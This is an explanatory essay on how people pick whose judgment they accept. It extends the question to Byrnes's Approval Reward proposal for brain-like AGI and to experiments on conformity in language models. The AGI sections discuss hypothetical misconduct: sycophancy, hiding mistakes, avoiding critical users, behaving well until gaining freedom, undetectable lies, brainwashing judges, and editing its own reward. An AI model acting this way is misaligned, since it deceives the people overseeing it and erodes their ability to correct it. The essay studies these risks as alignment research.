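Webster and Barbara Sobieszek extended the theory in a 1974 book, *Sources of Self-Evaluation*, to cover an evaluator's social status and cases with more than one evaluator. Status matters in their theory because people use it as a sign of ability when they have no better evidence. A participant who knows only that the evaluator is a professor may assume the professor is good at judging patterns, although being a professor doesn't make that likely. If she has watched him get the patterns wrong, his title should count for much less.

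The case is harder when two able evaluators contradict each other. Under Webster's original rules, a participant agrees with any source she has accepted, so she would have to believe that she is both good and bad at the task. She might instead treat the verdicts as cancelling out, settle on a view in between, or believe one evaluator and dismiss the other.

The averages in an experiment of this kind would hardly distinguish these reactions. With the worked values above, people who let the verdicts cancel would change 39% of their answers, and people who settled halfway would change about 35%, the midpoint of 11% and 58%. The average would also be about 35% if half the participants believed the favourable evaluator and half the unfavourable one. To tell these reactions apart, researchers need to look at each participant's score, because people who had picked a side would be near 11% or 58%,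 with few in between.

One of Webster's assumptions is that people are more likely to accept someone as an evaluator if they expect that person to perform well. This is often reasonable, since a good violinist can usually hear what is wrong with a pupil's playing. But judging and performing are different skills, and some excellent players are poor teachers.

### Following other people's attention

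Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out for themselves who is good at a task. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people do this partly by watching whom others respect. Their theory is about prestige, which is deference given freely to someone for skill or knowledge, rather than dominance, which is deference won by threat.

The theory begins with learners who want to copy the most skilled person they can find. A young hunter can learn more from an expert if the expert lets him come along, so he offers something in return, such as praise, help or gifts. The best hunters therefore attract the most followers. A newcomer who can't yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one can start with whoever has the most followers. Henrich and Gil-White thought natural selection favoured this habit because it saves learners a lot of time and error.

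Experiments with young children support part of the theory. In a 2012 study by Maciej Chudek and his colleagues, three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds of learning from the ignored one. A second study found that the effect depended on the kind of behavior. When the bystanders had watched an adult use objects, children copied her use of objects but not her taste in food.

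Adults sometimes rely on prestige more than they should. In a 2012 experiment by Curtis Atkisson and his colleagues, participants designed virtual arrowheads to get as much food as possible from hunting. They could see how well other players had done and how long people had spent looking at each player. They used both equally, although the scores were more useful.

A later experiment found more sensible behaviour. Charlotte Brand and her colleagues (2020) had 269 people take an online general knowledge quiz in which they could copy each other. Some players became prestigious simply because others copied them often. Participants used this prestige to decide whom to copy when it was a sign of success and they couldn't see the scores themselves. Perhaps quiz scores are easier to interpret than success at hunting with an unfamiliar arrowhead.

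Henrich and James Broesch (2011) asked Fijian villagers whom they would go to for advice about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. Villagers preferred people they thought were successful or knowledgeable in the subject, but they were also more likely to choose someone with a reputation in another of the subjects. Age, sex and living nearby mattered too. The study can't easily show whether people gained their reputations because others paid attention to them or got attention because of their reputations, since villagers have known each other for years and can see who catches fish.

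Most of these studies tested whom people copy, not whose judgment of themselves they accept. A violinist might copy a famous soloist's fingering from a video and never wonder what he would think of her. Under the theory, she has some reason to care, because a soloist who thought well of her might agree to teach her. But there is much less evidence that people care about the judgment of those they copy than there is for the claim about copying.

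### Where prestige misleads

Other people's attention is a useful clue only if some of those people have judged for themselves. If each newcomer follows the largest crowd, an early accident can make a mediocre hunter famous, and his later followers will add no evidence that he is good.

Prestige also spreads to subjects in which the person has no special skill, as it did to some extent in Fiji. Henrich and Gil-White's explanation is that a learner often can't tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so it may be safest to copy many of them. The drawback is that people may take a footballer's advice about medicine.

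In 2021, Brand and her colleagues tested how people choose whom to copy, using a quiz on several topics with 397 participants. When participants could see who had been copied most on the same topic, they overwhelmingly preferred that information to a player's prestige across all topics. But when they had to choose between prestige from a different topic and a meaningless player number, they chose the prestige. They knew that expertise in one topic was a weak guide to another, and used it only when they had nothing better. This was a reasonable guess because some people are good at quizzes in general, but it would be less reasonable to assume that a good footballer knows about vaccines.

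Prestige can sway experts within their own field. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and his colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. A laureate's record is some evidence that his work is good, but journals ask reviewers to read the paper for themselves, and these reviewers had the full text.

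Prestige doesn't always have an effect. In 2018 Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani found that putting a famous author's name on a quotation didn't make people prefer it. Prestige may have mattered more for the finance paper because a paper's quality is hard to judge even after a careful reading, whereas people can decide in a few seconds whether they like a sentence. But the two studies also differed in almost everything else.

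### Choosing judges who already agree

Ruth Hartley's research on college students, published between 1956 and 1960, suggests that people often change their views before they accept a judge, not after, as explanations based on competence and prestige imply. According to *Reference Groups*, her questionnaire measuring how far students had accepted their college as a reference group was elaborate and highly reliable, so careless measurement is unlikely to explain her results.

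Hartley found that students' personalities and needs mattered, as well as the match between their values and those they saw in the college. Students with a generally accepting personality took to new groups more easily. Students were also more likely to adopt the college as a reference group if they thought it would meet their personal needs. A student who admired scholarship and wanted intellectual company would have two reasons to care what the college thought of her, while a classmate who wanted only a qualification might not care at all.

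Some of what looks like group influence is therefore prior agreement. Suppose that 100 students enter a liberal college, 50 of them already liberal. Forty of the liberal students come to treat the college as a reference group, but only 10 of the others do. No student changes any opinion. At the end of the year, 80% of the students who use the college as a reference group are liberal, compared with 20% of the rest. A researcher who surveyed the students only then might conclude that the college had made the first group liberal.

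The college can also influence the students who admire it. If five of the ten non-liberal admirers become liberal, the share of liberals among admirers rises from 80% to 90%. Of the resulting 70-point gap between the two groups, 10 points would come from influence and 60 from prior agreement. To separate the two, a researcher has to know what the students believed when they arrived, which Newcomb's repeated questionnaires at Bennington partly recorded.

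Hartley's findings are similarly ambiguous. Students were more likely to accept the college when their values matched those they *saw* in it, but students often misjudge what people around them believe. Someone who likes a college for its friendly atmosphere may assume that it shares her politics. The apparent match would then be a result of accepting the college, not a cause. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask students about the college's values before they became attached to it, or compare the students' values with what the college's members actually believed.

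### Separating competence from the rest

In ordinary life, these causes usually occur together. A respected music teacher probably is skilled, has many admirers, likes her best pupils and shares their ideas about music. When a pupil takes her verdict seriously, any of these could be the reason.

In two experiments, Rascle et al. (2019) gave participants who had failed at a task feedback about the causes of their performance. The feedback came from someone with high or low expertise who either belonged to the participant's group or did not. In the first experiment, performance improved only when the source was an expert from the participant's own group. In the second, feedback from a member of the participant's own group again improved performance and expectations of success more when that member was an expert.

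This result limits what we can conclude from Webster. His able evaluator influenced participants without having any bond with them, but they only had to decide how far to trust their own judgment of some patterns. Rascle et al. studied people who had just failed and had to do better. People in that position may suspect that an outsider's criticism is hostile, or that a stranger's advice doesn't apply to them. They may believe an expert from another group and still not use the expert's advice.

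Competence also seems to attract some people who have no bond with the expert, such as the farmers who follow crop scientists. Whether people listen to experts can have serious consequences. Hyman's *Reference Groups* cites Robert Carlson's 1952 finding that how effectively Black people in the rural South dealt with syphilis varied with their reference groups. But patients who looked to doctors may already have had more schooling or lived nearer to a clinic, which could explain the difference instead.

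Of these four causes, competence has the best experimental support, at least for judgments of performance. Prestige works mainly as a substitute for it, and people in Brand's quizzes gave prestige less weight when they had better information about skill. Affection seems more closely tied to whose opinion hurts or pleases people than to whose opinion they believe, although Rosenberg's interviews can't show that affection is the cause. Prior agreement matters most where people are free to choose their judges and no test can show who is right, as with politics or religion. A voter can find a newspaper that shares her opinions more easily than a music student can find a competent teacher who praises her mistakes.

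Affection is the hardest to study, because an experimenter can describe a stranger as an expert but can't make a participant love that stranger during an experiment. One solution is to recruit pairs of real friends, give each participant the same verdict from either a friend or a stranger, and vary how much that person appears to know about the task. The researchers would have to record participants' opinions of their own work beforehand and choose at random whether the verdict agreed with them. Afterwards they would need to ask participants how much the verdict mattered to them and whether they thought it was true, two questions that Rosenberg kept separate.

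## Whether an approval-driven AI would choose its judges as people do

People care much more about some judges than others, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a brain mechanism to explain why. He is interested in it because someone may one day build brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns as the human brain does. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the part of a learning system that scores what happens and so shapes what the system comes to want. The human reward function makes pain bad, and food good when people are hungry. Byrnes thinks it also makes approval good, and he wants to know whether programmers should copy that part.

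Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to lead to AGI. He thinks they behave somewhat as if they wanted approval because they learned by imitating people who want it. A brain-like AGI would instead learn mainly from its rewards, so he expects it not to want approval unless its programmers add that desire.

### How Approval Reward works

Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for a proposed innate reward that people get when someone they like or admire seems to feel good about them. Disapproval has the opposite effect.

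*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes how the brain might produce the desire for approval. Suppose Zoe looks up and smiles at her colleague Sam. Innate detectors in Sam's brainstem respond to her face and gaze, and draw his attention to her. For a fraction of a second, the part of his brain that represents feelings stops responding to his own body and represents how Zoe seems to feel. If she seems pleased, Sam gets a small reward. Because she is looking at him, her pleasure is probably about him. After many such moments, he wants Zoe to feel good about him, not just to feel good.

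Two settings in Sam's brain adjust the reward. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether it is positive or negative, so if Sam saw Zoe as an enemy, her pleasure would annoy him. The reward's strength depends on bodily arousal, the brief jump in alertness when he notices her, which is greater when the other person seems more important. For example, Byrnes feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but talking to his boss feels more important, so he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel.

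Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on how someone sees another person and what that person is thinking about:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about them |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: they want the friend to be happy | Approval Reward: they want the friend to think well of them |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: they want the enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: they want to pick a fight |

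Byrnes calls the people whose approval matters most "friends and idols", meaning those who seem both friendly and important. He used to think that the more people admire someone, the more they want that person's approval. He now thinks importance matters more, since a boss one only mildly likes can still have a strong effect. Importance differs from usefulness. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could help him more.

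The neural circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls his examples of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he doesn't know which neurons would carry the friend-or-enemy setting. The latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint. He thinks the wish for approval is innate because small children crave admiration even when it brings them no obvious benefit, people in every culture seem to have the wish, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. These observations support an innate wish for approval, but they give little evidence about whether this circuit produces it.

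Byrnes's experience even seems to count against the circuit. If the circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other, but he has seen the two vary fairly independently. He suggests that some people react mainly when somebody looks at or speaks to them, and so learn to want approval, while others also react to people who haven't noticed them, and so learn compassion. Researchers could test this by measuring people's arousal in both situations, but so far his suggestion is only a way to reconcile the theory with everyday experience.

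People can also get Approval Reward by imagining approval. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks people sometimes call the resulting feeling pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can feel a little proud of wearing them alone at home.

Approval Reward differs from rewarding a machine when it pleases somebody, because imagined approval counts too. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it doing so, which gives it no reason to follow the rules when she can't see. A robot with Approval Reward could also get a reward for following them when no one is watching, by imagining what she would think.

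### Five ways to miss disapproval

Someone can disapprove of a person without causing any displeasure. Byrnes lists five ways this can happen, which he first described for sympathy in *Social drives 1*:

- The person pays no attention to the critic.
- They pay attention, but don't instinctively see the critic as a person.
- They see the critic as an enemy.
- They see the critic as unimportant, which weakens the reaction but doesn't remove it.
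- They believe the critic approves of them.

Byrnes argues that disapproval hurts, which motivates people to find ways to avoid it. A man whose friends disapprove of his hobby may stop mentioning it, drift away from them and find new friends who think it is cool. Powerful people have more choice of company and often surround themselves with flatterers. Their subordinates want their approval, so some who were frank at first become flatterers too.

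This fits Rosenberg's finding that children care more about a person's opinion when they believe that person thinks well of them. But the list, like Tesser's model of how people cope with a more successful friend, can explain almost any reaction after it happens. A better test would be to predict which of the five a person will choose.

### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might come to take pride in knowing about wine. In the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities love wine, so he takes it up and imagines how impressed they would be. In the desire-first route, Bob already loves the taste. He gets excited when he meets someone who talks about wine with enthusiasm, and this excitement turns into admiration. He then imagines that person's approval, which makes him proud of his hobby.

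Bob's own tastes may also affect him more directly, by influencing his sense of what other people feel. Byrnes gives the example of an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches anyway and repeats that he doesn't care, but the boy beams. Byrnes is unsure how this works in the brain.

The two routes are the ends of a spectrum, and both have parallels in research on people. In prestige theory, learners pick a model and then copy many of that person's habits, which is closer to the person-first route. Hartley's students accepted their college more readily when they already shared its values, which is closer to the desire-first route.

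The person-first route is attractive to designers because they could choose the judge, but they still couldn't control what an AGI does to win the judge's approval. Suppose they make an AGI care what Hugh thinks. Hugh may be pleased when the AGI tells him the truth, when it flatters him and when it hides a mistake. All these cases share is his approval, so Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to pursue approval by whatever means work. He also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across. The likely result is sycophancy, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful.

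Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give an AGI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, hoping it would come to admire clear and honest people and take pride in being like them. He thinks his own scrupulousness about honesty developed this way, and admits that this may be part of why the plan appeals to him.

Byrnes points out that a dislike of confusion would not by itself make an AGI safe, because any system that pursues goals has reason to understand the world. A swindler, for example, may hate being confused but enjoy confusing others. The plan works only if the AGI's love of understanding extends to how it treats people, and this is the step Byrnes understands least. Designers would also have less control over the AGI's choice of judge, since its own tastes would decide whom it admired.

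### Similarity and visibility

Byrnes doesn't ask whether each human rule for choosing judges would apply to an AGI. Unless credited to him or another researcher, the answers below are inferences from his model and from research on people. Nobody can test them until a brain-like AGI exists.

Programmers would have to make Approval Reward work in a machine before any of these rules could apply. According to Byrnes, the AGI would need concepts of human feelings that its reward function could read, detectors that made it use those concepts when it met or thought about people, and a link from the feelings to a reward. He leans towards finding the concepts with interpretability (working out what the patterns inside a learned model represent) but has no complete method.

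According to Festinger, people compare themselves with others near their own level because they want to know how good they are. Approval Reward doesn't give an AGI that desire, because it concerns how people feel about the AGI, not how the AGI ranks. An AGI would probably want to know its abilities anyway, since it couldn't plan well without knowing them, but it could often test itself instead of comparing itself with others. If it did want a comparison, the ideal one would be with a copy of itself, which would differ only in what had happened since the copying.

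Similarity may also affect whose approval counts at all. In Byrnes's model, innate responses to faces, voices and other signs help determine what someone reacts to as a person. Designers could choose what an AGI's detectors responded to. Byrnes would tune them to people and not to animals, and rely on people's own concern for animals to protect the animals. Designers would also have to decide whether the AGI should react to its copies as people. A detector for human voices wouldn't respond to a copy that communicated in text, but the AGI might still come to care about the copy, much as people come to care about characters in novels. A copy would be a poor judge, because it would share the AGI's tastes and most of its mistakes.

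An AGI that is very unlike humans may also misread their approval. Byrnes thinks people assume by default that others feel as they would, and correct the assumption when they notice it is wrong. Such an AGI's first guesses about Hugh would probably be worse than another human's, so it might conform to standards he doesn't hold, much as Bennington's first-years overestimated how conservative everyone was. A highly intelligent AGI should discover its mistakes faster than the students did.

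Designers can control visibility more easily, at least at first, because they decide who can talk to the AGI and what it can read. In the plan Byrnes currently likes best, the AGI could read every book and website but not alter them, and would discuss the risks of advanced AI with people. Hugh would have an advantage over the authors it read, since Byrnes thinks the reward is strongest when somebody is paying attention to the person who receives it. But the AGI would also know about Socrates, Jesus, thousands of film characters and everyone who had ever criticised Hugh. Unlike a villager, who can choose judges only from a few neighbours, this AGI would hardly be limited by visibility, so its tastes would matter more.

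Copying an AGI could again narrow the circle of people whose approval it seeks. The Los Angeles students made different public decisions about the same SAT course depending on which classmates were in the room. If a company ran a thousand copies of an AGI, each serving a different office, each copy might learn to please its own office. Designers could prevent this by regularly restoring every copy to the same earlier state, but the copies would then also lose any useful standards they had learned.

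### Self-protection

In Byrnes's model, disapproval is unpleasant and there are several ways to avoid feeling it, so an AGI with Approval Reward would need no extra motive to protect itself from criticism. Designers could block some of these ways, and Byrnes suggests permanently fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" so that no critic could become an enemy. He worries that an AGI with no spite might fail to recognise spite in others, because it would use its own feelings to represent theirs. So it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

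Designers might also try to make Hugh permanently important to the AGI, but this could backfire. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself and that this is why many autistic people avoid eye contact. If he is right, an AGI that found every word from Hugh overwhelming would have a reason to avoid him.

The other ways are harder to block. An AGI could attend to something else, think of Hugh as a mere source of text, or believe he was pleased when he wasn't. Intelligence should make that false belief harder to keep up, but it would also help the AGI persuade Hugh that its work was excellent, which would make the belief true.

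People threatened by a friend's success can see less of the friend, as Tesser's musician might. An AGI that could choose its users might drop the critical ones, or leave them to a copy and spend its own time with admirers. It could do this without any hostility. In Byrnes's account, powerful people end up among flatterers because flattery feels nice. An AGI might end up among them faster because it could deal with more people and quickly learn which of them praised it.

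### Competence, prestige and the hope of joining a group

Webster's participants were more likely to believe an evaluator who seemed capable. An AGI that followed this rule would believe Hugh on subjects he understood better than it did, such as what he wants from his own life. There would be fewer such subjects as the AGI improved.

But in Byrnes's model, the strength of Approval Reward depends on how important a judge seems, not how competent he is. So the AGI might stop believing Hugh's verdicts and still want his praise. Rosenberg's boy, who wants his father's approval without trusting his opinion of a sketch, might likewise learn to draw whatever his father likes. An AGI in this position would be especially likely to become sycophantic, because it would still find Hugh's praise rewarding but would no longer learn anything from it.

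One response is to make Hugh a better judge. In the 2010s the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, AI systems that would do only what their human overseers would want. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Hugh could in principle rate the system's decisions using powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a lot of time. One approval-directed system could also help him oversee a more capable successor. But in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes doubts that the algorithms Christiano proposed for building such agents would work very well. Better oversight would also solve only half of the problem described above, because it would make Hugh's verdicts more reliable but wouldn't stop the AGI from preferring a flattering verdict to a correct one.

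People rely on prestige mainly when they can't easily tell who is skilled. A very capable AGI could usually check for itself, so it would have less need to rely on prestige to find experts. Fame might still affect whose approval it wanted, as it does for Byrnes with Tom Hanks. Designers could influence this by choosing what the AGI read about different people. Prestige would be less reliable if there were copies of the AGI, because if each copy admired whoever the others were paying attention to, an early accident could lead them all to admire almost anyone.

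The hope of joining a group would carry over to an AGI least easily, because Approval Reward doesn't by itself make anyone want to join one. Merton's aspirants adopt a group's values because they want to get in and think they can. For an AGI to do the same, it would need a group that could admit it, a reason to want to join and a belief that it could. Designers might offer something similar to membership, such as more freedom to act for systems that had earned people's trust.

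The same offer would attract pretenders. Like a private who just gives the answers his officers want, an AGI could behave well until it had the freedom it wanted. If it decided that people would never accept it, or that it no longer needed them to, the offer would lose its effect. An AGI that could copy itself could also form its own group and set the terms of entry, which no private can do.

### Can approval restrain a system more powerful than its judges?

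Byrnes has argued both sides of this question in a written dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist first says that a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it, and had enough power, could brainwash them into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

Fear of exposure wouldn't help much either. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody catching him and feels ashamed. People can rarely be certain of getting away with a lie, but a superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could detect. The pessimist concludes that approval restrains people only because they have roughly equal power and can catch and shame each other.

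The optimist replies that pride doesn't require a real audience. In the comments on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes says his self-image might come partly from admiring a cartoon character or Jesus, and that he might feel proud of acting in ways he imagines they would approve of. William James described a similar case, a man who defies his family and friends because he believes that better judges would approve. Because a cartoon character isn't real, no one can brainwash it into approving of them, however powerful they are.

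But an imagined judge is also easy to misread, because a cartoon character can't object when the AGI gets it wrong, as a real Hugh could. It approves of whatever the AGI thinks it would approve of. The AGI in the optimist's example therefore still has a motive to imagine a lenient judge, even though it has no motive to manipulate one.

The pessimist also argues that pride needs occasional contact with real people, because people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble during 30 years of great power in Singapore. One favourable example is weak evidence, especially since, as Byrnes notes, Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist also suggests that designers might find what makes this contact necessary and adjust it so that an AGI could do without the contact.

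Any such adjustment would have to account for how emotional reactions change with experience. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. Byrnes thinks the idea of disapproval similarly still affects people somewhat, at least in the short term, when they know nobody will find out. If an AGI's reactions kept updating, it might gradually learn that secret lies have no bad consequences and stop feeling bad about them. If designers stopped the updates, it might keep its scruples but react badly to situations nobody had foreseen. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

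His strongest argument for the optimist is that fear of exposure may not be what keeps him honest. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even if he knows it will annoy them. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest and correct, not about avoiding disapproval. This is one man's report about himself, and people often misjudge their own motives. But it suggests a useful experiment in which researchers separately vary whether a lie will come to light and whether anyone would disapprove of it.

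Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive extreme differences in power, but only if designers set them up in the right way. He also warns against mistaking caution for kindness, because an AGI that merely feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

Several commenters on Byrnes's work doubt that approval would be enough. One pointed out that approval works in humans partly because people can't edit their own minds and are hard to fool for long, whereas an AGI might be able to change its own reward or trick its judges. Byrnes said he shared these concerns and had no proof either way. Another commenter argued that approval matters only if the AGI cares about the approver. Animals have preferences too, but people rarely treat an animal's reaction as a guide to how they should behave.

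This last objection is a problem for the importance setting, because if arousal tracks how much is at stake in dealing with someone, Hugh should seem very important while he can shut the AGI down and less so once he can't. His disapproval would then have less effect just when people most needed it. Byrnes's reaction to Tom Hanks gives some reason for hope, because Hanks seems important to him despite having no power over him. An AGI might regard people the same way, but nobody knows how to ensure that it would.

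A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* questioned the comparison with humans, because if people have the same difficulty judging those more capable than they are, their example can't show that the problem is solvable. Byrnes answered that he was using humans only to show that imagined approval can motivate someone, not that people can supervise a more capable mind.

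Others would rely on something besides approval. One commenter favoured risk-averse AIs, an idea that the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Such a system would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that the payment matters only while people control what the system can get, because a system that can act freely in the world can take what it wants without much risk.

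Even an AGI that never defied its judges might change what they approve of. Byrnes thinks an AGI with Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good, and that with no other motive it might put everyone on heroin. Approval Reward should discourage this, because people would object. His pessimist fears that the AGI would instead shift social norms gradually until people stopped objecting. The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight would notice where this was leading and see it as wrong. That answer depends on the AGI judging the whole plan by people's present standards. If it judged each step by the standards people held at the time, it might find nothing to object to.

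### Arbitrary status games

People can also come to approve of almost anything. The AI safety writer Wei Dai has argued that much of human morality comes from competition for status, which frightens him because different groups can come to reward very different things. Byrnes partly agrees. He says people may enjoy an activity or believe in a principle only because others do, and nobody can predict which ones a group will settle on.

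Punishment helps keep such a game going. Byrnes says people learn that when someone gets angry at another person, it's usually because they value whatever that person violated. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can win Doris's approval by being honest or by getting angry at liars. The same would work if Doris valued baggy jeans. A commenter objected that Approval Reward can't explain how people first learned to punish each other. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts come first, such as when one sister doesn't get pizza because the other wants sushi, and that people then learn what anger signals.

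A society of AGI copies might develop its own status games, with more players than any school and much faster exchanges. Designers could give the copies a shared taste for something other than status, as the desire-first route would. But people with similar tastes, such as wine lovers, still compete over details that outsiders find trivial.

Byrnes gives status a smaller role than Wei Dai does. He points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and he argues that the wish for status is one of several results of Approval Reward, not the goal behind all of them. Another commenter asked how a truth-seeking AGI would decide which truths to pursue, and suspected that people make this choice through a subconscious calculation about status. Byrnes answered that the AGI should also care about the long-term future and take pride in its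 principles. That would give it reasons to choose important questions, but a thousand copies of it could still admire whichever copy answered an unimportant question most cleverly.

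## What present language models show about whose judgment they follow

Researchers have tested whose answers today's language models follow, though nobody can test a brain-like AGI yet. Companies first train these models to predict text, mostly written by people, and then adjust them, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Neither step builds in anything like Byrnes's Approval Reward, so these experiments can't show how an AGI with that reward would choose whose judgment to follow.

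Language models are also poor evidence of human-like motives, because a model may defer to professors simply because people in its training text do. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have learned only to predict text, favoured the "we" group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. The base models had no group to belong to, so they probably picked up the pattern from human writing.

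### Yielding to a majority

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, and then again after reading scripted answers from six other "agents". The averages below are for the largest model in each of five series, and cover only the questions the model got right alone.

| What the six agents did | Correct answers that became wrong |
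|---|---|
| Gave the wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% |

In the last row, models gave up a correct answer after an unreliable group endorsed it. They may have treated the group as a negative reference group, or they may have doubted the answer because the group had a bad record.

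Unanimity affected the models, though not always in the way it affects people. Llama 3 70B's error rate with the unreliable group fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six agents agreed. In human experiments, a single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity, but Qwen2 72B made more errors when one agent disagreed with a group that had earlier been reliable.

The researchers also asked these two models to explain the answers they had changed. Of Llama's 254 explanations, 160 acknowledged the others' influence, compared with only 7 of Qwen's 260. Similarly, most of Sherif's participants denied that the group had influenced them. A model's explanation is just more generated text, so neither figure shows what caused the changes.

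When a question has a right answer, other agents' replies are evidence about it, so a model can follow them without social pressure. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, therefore had six models vote on whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to the colleagues' choice more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but switched much more often when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review.

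The people in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also conformed more when others could identify them. GPT-5.1 has no career to protect, but the prompt supplied an audience and a reason to please it, and human writing often describes employees who agree with their colleagues before a review.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. YS instructed 16 of them to oppose the policy privately and told them that they wanted to fit in. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of these opponents conformed in public. The range was still 52% to 92% after YS removed both the instruction about fitting in and the suggestion that most others supported the policy. Whether the policy came from peers or from leadership made no significant difference.

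These rates include opponents who said something neutral, which may just be politeness. The "private belief" was also a line in the prompt, so the experiment shows that agents often didn't voice an opinion they had been given, which is different from hiding one they had formed themselves.

Models may come to agree without influencing each other. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, identified three biases that can look like influence. Models drift towards their own default view of a topic, tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and stay close to the first speaker's position. Two copies of a model could therefore converge on their shared default view without either persuading the other.

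### Experts, friends and other models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour text written by models. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person and others written by models, and asked models which item to recommend. Models chose the item with GPT-4's description 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People comparing the same texts chose the item with GPT-4's description 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

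The human figures are the main evidence that the models weren't just choosing better writing, but they come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each type of item. People and models hardly differed on film summaries by the older GPT-3.5.

Because the models were not told who had written each text, Yu (2025) argued in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the preference may not depend on recognising an AI author. Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, supports this argument. It tested whether a model prefers its own writing more than would be expected from how much all the models like that text and how much that model likes AI text in general. The average excess was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected an excess of five points but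 could have missed a smaller one. The models seem to share a preference for a certain style, with little sign that they favour their own text in particular.

Żatuchin did find a large excess, about 15 points, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using two passages, one of which a model had written. A passage that a model writes tends to repeat the answer that model would have given anyway. Like Hartley's students, the models may have favoured a source because they already agreed with it.

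Other experiments tell the model who gave an answer. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and attributed the same answers to friends, human experts or other language models. In one experiment, nine sources of the same kind all gave the same answer. In another, one human disagreed with one language model, and the researchers recorded which one the tested model moved towards if it changed its answer.

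| Task | Followed nine experts' wrong answer | Followed nine models' wrong answer | Changes towards an expert | Changes towards a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

The expert label clearly mattered, but being human seems to have added little. Groups of friends had about as much influence as groups of models. When a friend disagreed with a model, only 4% to 13% of answers changed, mostly toward the model's answer. The researchers could have tested the effect of being human more directly by including an AI expert.

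In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a similar result using a finer scale of expertise. They added one line to exam questions saying that a person of a certain rank favoured a certain answer. Without this line, a small DeepSeek-R1 model got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right. Its score fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student suggested a wrong answer, by 9.3 when a chief resident did, and by 35.6 when a board-certified physician did.

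Mammen and colleagues found this pattern broadly across 11 models, but some results are odd. Qwen 2.5 14B did better on algebra problems after a wrong hint than with no hint. Its score without a hint must have understated its ability, perhaps because it had trouble with the answer format, so the changes in its accuracy are a poor measure of deference.

Nationality can matter as well as rank. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that every model they tested agreed less with a statement when told it came from a Chinese person. The effect was especially strong in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese company's model, so loyalty to the model's country of origin can't explain it.

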